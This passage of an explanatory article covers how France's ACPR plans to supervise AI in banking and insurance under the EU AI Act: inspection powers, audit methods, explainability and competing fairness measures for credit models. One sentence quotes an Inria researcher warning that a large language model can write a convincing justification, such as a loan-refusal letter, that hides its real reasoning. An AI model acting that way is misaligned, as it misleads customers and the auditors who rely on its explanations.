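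The argument has some force in finance, where customers can rarely inspect the model used to set a premium or refuse a loan. A bank that has to withdraw a discriminatory model after two years has gained little from launching it quickly. But Beau stated the claim as a conviction and gave no evidence that regulated AI spreads faster or earns more. The claim is also in slight tension with his other thesis, because if existing rules already cover most of what the AI Act requires, the Act can add only so much trust. Beau could reply that customers have the least reason to trust a bank's word on discrimination and opacity. That would be a good reply, but it would make the new elements the most valuable part of the Act rather than a short supplement to the rest.

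The industry has mostly asked for time and clarity. Clancy (2026) reported in June, in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, that banks welcomed the postponement of the high-risk requirements. The Luxembourg bankers' association has focused on getting ordinary regression models excluded from the Act.

Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, agreed that insurers' governance and risk management already reflect the principles in EIOPA's draft opinion, but complained that the draft covered too many areas and risked creating more confusion. It wanted EIOPA to treat providers separately from deployers, customer-facing systems from internal ones, and generative AI from older machine learning, and to state the opinion's objective for each law. AAE (2025), the association of Europe's actuaries, was more positive about the final version and said it clarified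 how insurance law applies to AI outside the high-risk list.

These comments concern EU texts and don't respond to Beau, but Insurance Europe's request is relevant to his method. Beau wants supervisors to read the laws flexibly and look for common ground. A compliance department may prefer to know exactly which article requires what, because a flexible reading saves the firm work only if the firm can predict it.

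The European Parliament's position is closer to Beau's. According to the European Commission's summary of the November 2025 resolution, Parliament considered existing financial legislation, complemented by the AI Act, largely sufficient for current uses of AI. It also warned against "gold-plating", which means adding national requirements on top of EU law.

Consumers would lose nothing if the ACPR abolished duplicate reports, which don't help a person whose bank has wrongly refused them a loan. But "verify once" could hurt consumers if it came to mean that a supervisor had checked a model's effect on the bank's capital and nobody had checked its effect on them.

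## How would the ACPR examine AI systems?

The ACPR would examine only some of the AI systems under its authority, and a few of them in depth. Beau set out three principles in December 2024 and repeated them in February 2025. First, the ACPR would carry out "market surveillance" in the Act's sense, which mainly means finding systems that are likely to break the rules. Second, it would set priorities by risk. Third, it would draw on its prudential supervision wherever it could, for instance by using what its inspectors already know about how a bank builds and controls its models.

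Under its July 2026 roadmap, the ACPR first collects information, then rates the risks, and then chooses what to inspect. Beau said in Lisbon that its supervisory role does not mean continuously monitoring every AI system in finance.

Beau also insisted that selecting systems does not mean "settling for minimal oversight". Leaving most systems alone should free the ACPR's specialists for "under-the-hood" inspections, in which they examine an algorithm's technical characteristics and discuss them with the firm. In December 2024 he said that the supervisor cannot simply "tick boxes". In his article he said that firms cannot do so either, and that competent people who understand the algorithms in depth must manage and monitor them. A bank with perfect documentation for its credit-scoring model would therefore still have a problem if the only person who understood the model had left.

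This approach works only if the ACPR picks the right systems, and discrimination is easy to miss. Rejected applicants rarely know how a model treated other people, and Chhun and colleagues point out that they may not even know an algorithm was involved, so few will complain. Prudential supervision may not reveal the problem either. The ACPR would probably have to ask firms for results by group before deciding whom to inspect. Its roadmap doesn't specify what information it will collect.

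### What the ACPR could demand

Article 74(12) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test those systems, where appropriate through a remote connection.

Source code is harder to get. Under Article 74(13), the authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. For a credit score, this limit probably matters little, since running the model on test cases usually reveals more about discrimination than reading its code.

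The provider must grant this access. If a bank buys its score from a software company, the ACPR would have to ask that company for the training data.

When a system presents a risk and breaches the Act, Article 79 lets the authority order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the firm fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Fifteen working days is very little time to retrain and test a credit model, so a bank would probably need an older model or a manual procedure to fall back on.

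Article 99 caps fines for breaching most provider and deployer duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion, the cap is €300 million. Giving the authority misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. France still has to pass the law that would designate the ACPR and put penalties in place.

### The audit method

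The ACPR does not yet have a finished method for auditing AI systems. In Lisbon, Beau said the method should cover a system's governance as well as its performance, robustness, fairness, explainability and cybersecurity. The ACPR's slides list the same technical areas as priorities, along with privacy.

For a credit score, governance would cover who approved the model, who monitors it and who can override it. Performance is how well the score predicts defaults, and robustness is whether it still predicts them well when conditions change. Beau warned in February 2025 that models that adjust their own parameters in real time can drift quickly. An inspector looking at cybersecurity and privacy might test whether an attacker could corrupt the training data or extract customers' information from the model.

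The ACPR published discussion papers on AI in 2018 and 2020, and the second proposed principles for data, performance, stability and explainability. ACPR staff say fairness is probably the newest part of the work.

### Explanations for different people

Beau argues that the right explanation of an AI system's result depends on who needs it. When a loan is refused, for example, the loan officer who uses the system's score must understand its workings and limits well enough to avoid both blind trust and systematic mistrust. It would help the officer to know, for instance, that the score is unreliable for people who have recently become self-employed.

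The customer needs the reason for the decision, such as debts that are too high for their income. The controllers who monitor the system, and above all the auditors who review it, need more advanced technical explanations to judge its performance, reliability and compliance. They might want to see how an applicant's score changes when only their income changes.

Beau says this last right belongs to customers in direct contact with an algorithm. Article 86 of the Act is broader for the two high-risk uses in finance. A person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and the main elements of that decision, even if they dealt only with a loan officer.

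According to the ACPR's slides, explaining an AI model requires both producing an explanation and ensuring that its audience understands it. The usual techniques approximate how a model behaves, either overall or in a single case. From earlier work, including a practical exercise in 2021, the staff concluded that people too often treat explainability as a purely technical matter and that explanations can mislead.

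Jean-Michel Loubès, a research director at Inria, the French research institute for digital science, warned at the ACPR's July meeting that a large language model can produce a credible justification without revealing how it reached its result. If a bank used one to write refusal letters, the letters could sound convincing whatever the real reason.

The ACPR plans a discussion paper on explainability for the last quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027.

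### Why deleting gender does not work

On fairness, the discussion paper by Chhun and colleagues is the best guide to what inspectors might ask, though it is not an official ACPR position. Firms long tried to prevent discrimination by leaving sensitive variables out of their models, which Chhun and colleagues call "fairness through ignorance" (translated). This fails because other variables can stand in for the missing ones. For example, a postcode, type of phone or spending pattern may reveal a good deal about someone's ethnic origin.

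The ACPR's slides illustrate this with car insurance data from Charpentier (2024), in which the claim rate was 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women. A logistic regression estimated the rate from variables other than gender. With only two variables, its results already differed markedly between men and women. With ten, the model had almost reconstructed gender.

The law allows some variables that are correlated with gender. Chhun and colleagues cite the European Commission's guidance on the *Test-Achats* judgment. Under that guidance, car insurers may use engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine power is directly related to risk. Insurers may not use the driver's height, which distinguishes men from women but has no objective connection with risk.

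Credit models have the same problem. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression that used no sensitive data still gave one ethnic and socioeconomic group favourable decisions at only 67% of the comparison group's rate. A neural network predicted defaults better, but the figure fell to 58%.

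Alcarva could correct much of this by changing the weight of past applications in the training data. This raised the figure to 85% and lowered the model's score by only 1.1 points out of 100 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. However, the result comes from one lender's data, and researchers still disagree about whether making a model fairer must make it less accurate.

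### Three definitions of fairness

Firms therefore have to compare a model's results across groups. Chhun and colleagues describe three families of measures, which for a loan decision work as follows:

- **Independence:** the lender approves the same share of each group.
- **Separation:** among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group. The same is true among people who would default.
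- **Sufficiency:** among approved applicants, the same share of each group repays. Among refused applicants, the same share of each group would have defaulted.

In symbols, these are D ⊥ G, D ⊥ G | R and R ⊥ G | D, where D is the decision, G is the group and R is whether the person repays. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given".

In an example adapted from the paper, groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 80 in A and 60 in B would repay. In both groups, the lender approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not.

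| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and would repay | 72 of 80 | 54 of 60 |
| Approved, but would default | 2 of 20 | 4 of 40 |
| Total approved | 74 | 58 |
| Share of approved who repay | 97.3% | 93.1% |
| Share of refused who would have defaulted | 69.2% | 85.7% |

Separation holds because the lender makes errors at the same rate in both groups. Independence fails because it approves 74 people in A and 58 in B. Sufficiency also fails because an approved applicant from A is more likely to repay than one from B. Group B has twice as many people who would default, so with the same 10% error rate, the lender approves four of them in B and two in A, even though it approves fewer people overall in B.

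Suppose the lender wanted independence instead and gave 66 of the same 132 loans to each group. Even if it could predict perfectly who would repay, it would have to refuse 14 people in A who would repay and lend to six in B who would not.

Sufficiency has a different drawback. If, in both groups, 95% of approved applicants repay and 80% of refused applicants would have defaulted, the lender approves 80 people in A but only about 53 in B. It then approves 95% of the applicants in A who would repay, and about 84% of those in B.

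Better modelling cannot remove this conflict entirely. When groups repay at different rates, no useful model can satisfy any two of the three definitions at once, except in special cases, such as when the model never makes a mistake.

The paper describes a dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had classed 45% of black defendants as high-risk, against 23% of white defendants. The program's defenders replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both sides could be right about the figures, because ProPublica was applying separation and the defenders were applying sufficiency.

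### The choice this leaves

Someone has to decide which definition matters most for each use. To Chhun and colleagues, French and EU law does not currently seem to require independence in finance. Even *Test-Achats*, which bans using gender to set insurance prices, doesn't require men and women to pay the same on average. Chhun and colleagues also consider independence a poor fit when groups differ substantially in risk.

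The paper's choice between the other two measures depends on which mistake is worse. Sufficiency suits a lender that mainly wants to avoid loans people cannot repay, while separation suits one that mainly wants to avoid refusing people who can. The paper notes that this second goal is in line with the aims of the AI Act, but it does not recommend one measure for every case.

Separation also has a serious difficulty. When risks differ between groups, it usually requires a different cut-off for each group. Two applicants with the same predicted risk could then get different answers because they belong to different groups. The paper acknowledges that this raises legal and ethical questions but does not settle them. A bank could hardly adopt such cut-offs with confidence until a court or an authority settled them.

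The measurements are also less certain than the table suggests. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate this, with methods that have had mixed success. If a firm tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if the model is perfectly fair. In a very small group, a real gap may not show up. The paper therefore recommends that firms report confidence intervals and the smallest gap that each test could have detected.

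Firms also have to choose which groups to compare. A model may treat men and women equally overall but treat women under 25 badly, so the ACPR's *Discussion paper “Algorithmic Fairness in the Financial Sector” Consultation questionnaire* (2026) encourages firms to combine variables where they have enough data. Firms can test only with the data they hold, which is mostly gender, age and address, plus health data for some insurance. A bank that does not record ethnic origin cannot directly test for ethnic discrimination. The Act allows firms to process such data for this purpose under strict conditions, and the ACPR asks whether they need to collect more of it.

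American authorities have long judged gaps between groups by a rule of thumb from employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate suggests a problem. Group B's approval rate in the example is 78% of group A's, so the lender would fail this test, though it would pass with two more approvals in B. Chhun and colleagues find no scientific basis for 80% or any other universal threshold, and prefer to judge each case by the size of the gap, its statistical reliability and its effects on people.

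This is sensible, but it would make breaches harder to establish. A firm could choose whichever definition makes its model look best and write a plausible justification afterwards. The ACPR could guard against this by asking for results on all three measures and checking when the firm made its choice. The authors suggest that the board approve a written fairness policy and receive regular reports, which would at least make clear who was responsible.

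### Who would do the work

The ACPR will need people who can question a bank's data scientists on equal terms. It has set up a task force drawn from all its business lines, which Beau says is working on legal questions, internal organisation, cooperation with other authorities and auditing. In Lisbon he called recruiting specialists "no small challenge". He has not said how many specialists the ACPR has or needs. For comparison, the CNIL has an AI unit of seven people, according to its presentation at the ACPR's July meeting.

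The ACPR is also counting on outside help. The CNIL is developing its own methods for auditing AI systems. Experts from the CNIL, Inria and PEReN reviewed the fairness paper before publication. INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security created in early 2025, aims to produce tools and test protocols that market surveillance authorities can use directly. Beau also mentions private firms that specialise in compliance technology.

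These sources of help overlap, because Inria and PEReN are both partners in INESIA. Other French authorities will also want the same experts when the high-risk rules take effect. The ACPR could probably borrow a specialist for a difficult question about method, but it would need its own staff for regular inspections.

The ACPR already uses AI itself, for example to translate technical documents, transcribe phone calls and analyse advertisements. Beau argues that this experience helps supervisors understand the technology's benefits and risks.

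### Writing the methods with the firms

In December 2024, Beau called for volunteer firms to help develop practical methods for applying and supervising the Act. The ACPR then held workshops on fairness with banks and insurers in spring and autumn 2025. Chhun and colleagues report that the participating firms' work on fairness was recent and limited, although these firms were probably among the most advanced. The firms compared groups almost entirely by one variable at a time, and they wanted supervisors or legislators to set clearer rules. The ACPR planned to begin one-to-one workshops on explainability in summer 2026, based on AI systems that firms already use.

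Firms that help write the inspection method they will face may steer it towards tests that are cheap to run and easy to pass. The firms with the worst models are also unlikely to volunteer, and people whom a model has wrongly refused do not attend the workshops.

Beau argues for cooperation because supervisors and firms "share many challenges" and will overcome them more easily together. He said in Lisbon that the workshops help the ACPR move faster and more concretely. His argument has some merit, since a supervisor that has never seen how a bank builds its credit score could easily design a test that doesn't work, and firms can't meet expectations that nobody has explained to them. The outside reviewers and the public consultation also give people other than the volunteers some influence.

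The danger seems small when firms explain how their systems work or what data they have. It is greater when they help decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, because they have a direct financial interest in the answer. In its questionnaire, the ACPR asks how to choose and justify the limit, and much of the questionnaire is about firms' own practices.

The consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and the ACPR promised a summary by the end of the year. Neither that summary nor the explainability paper seems to have appeared by early December, though neither was overdue. It is unclear whether the industry meeting planned for autumn 2026 took place.
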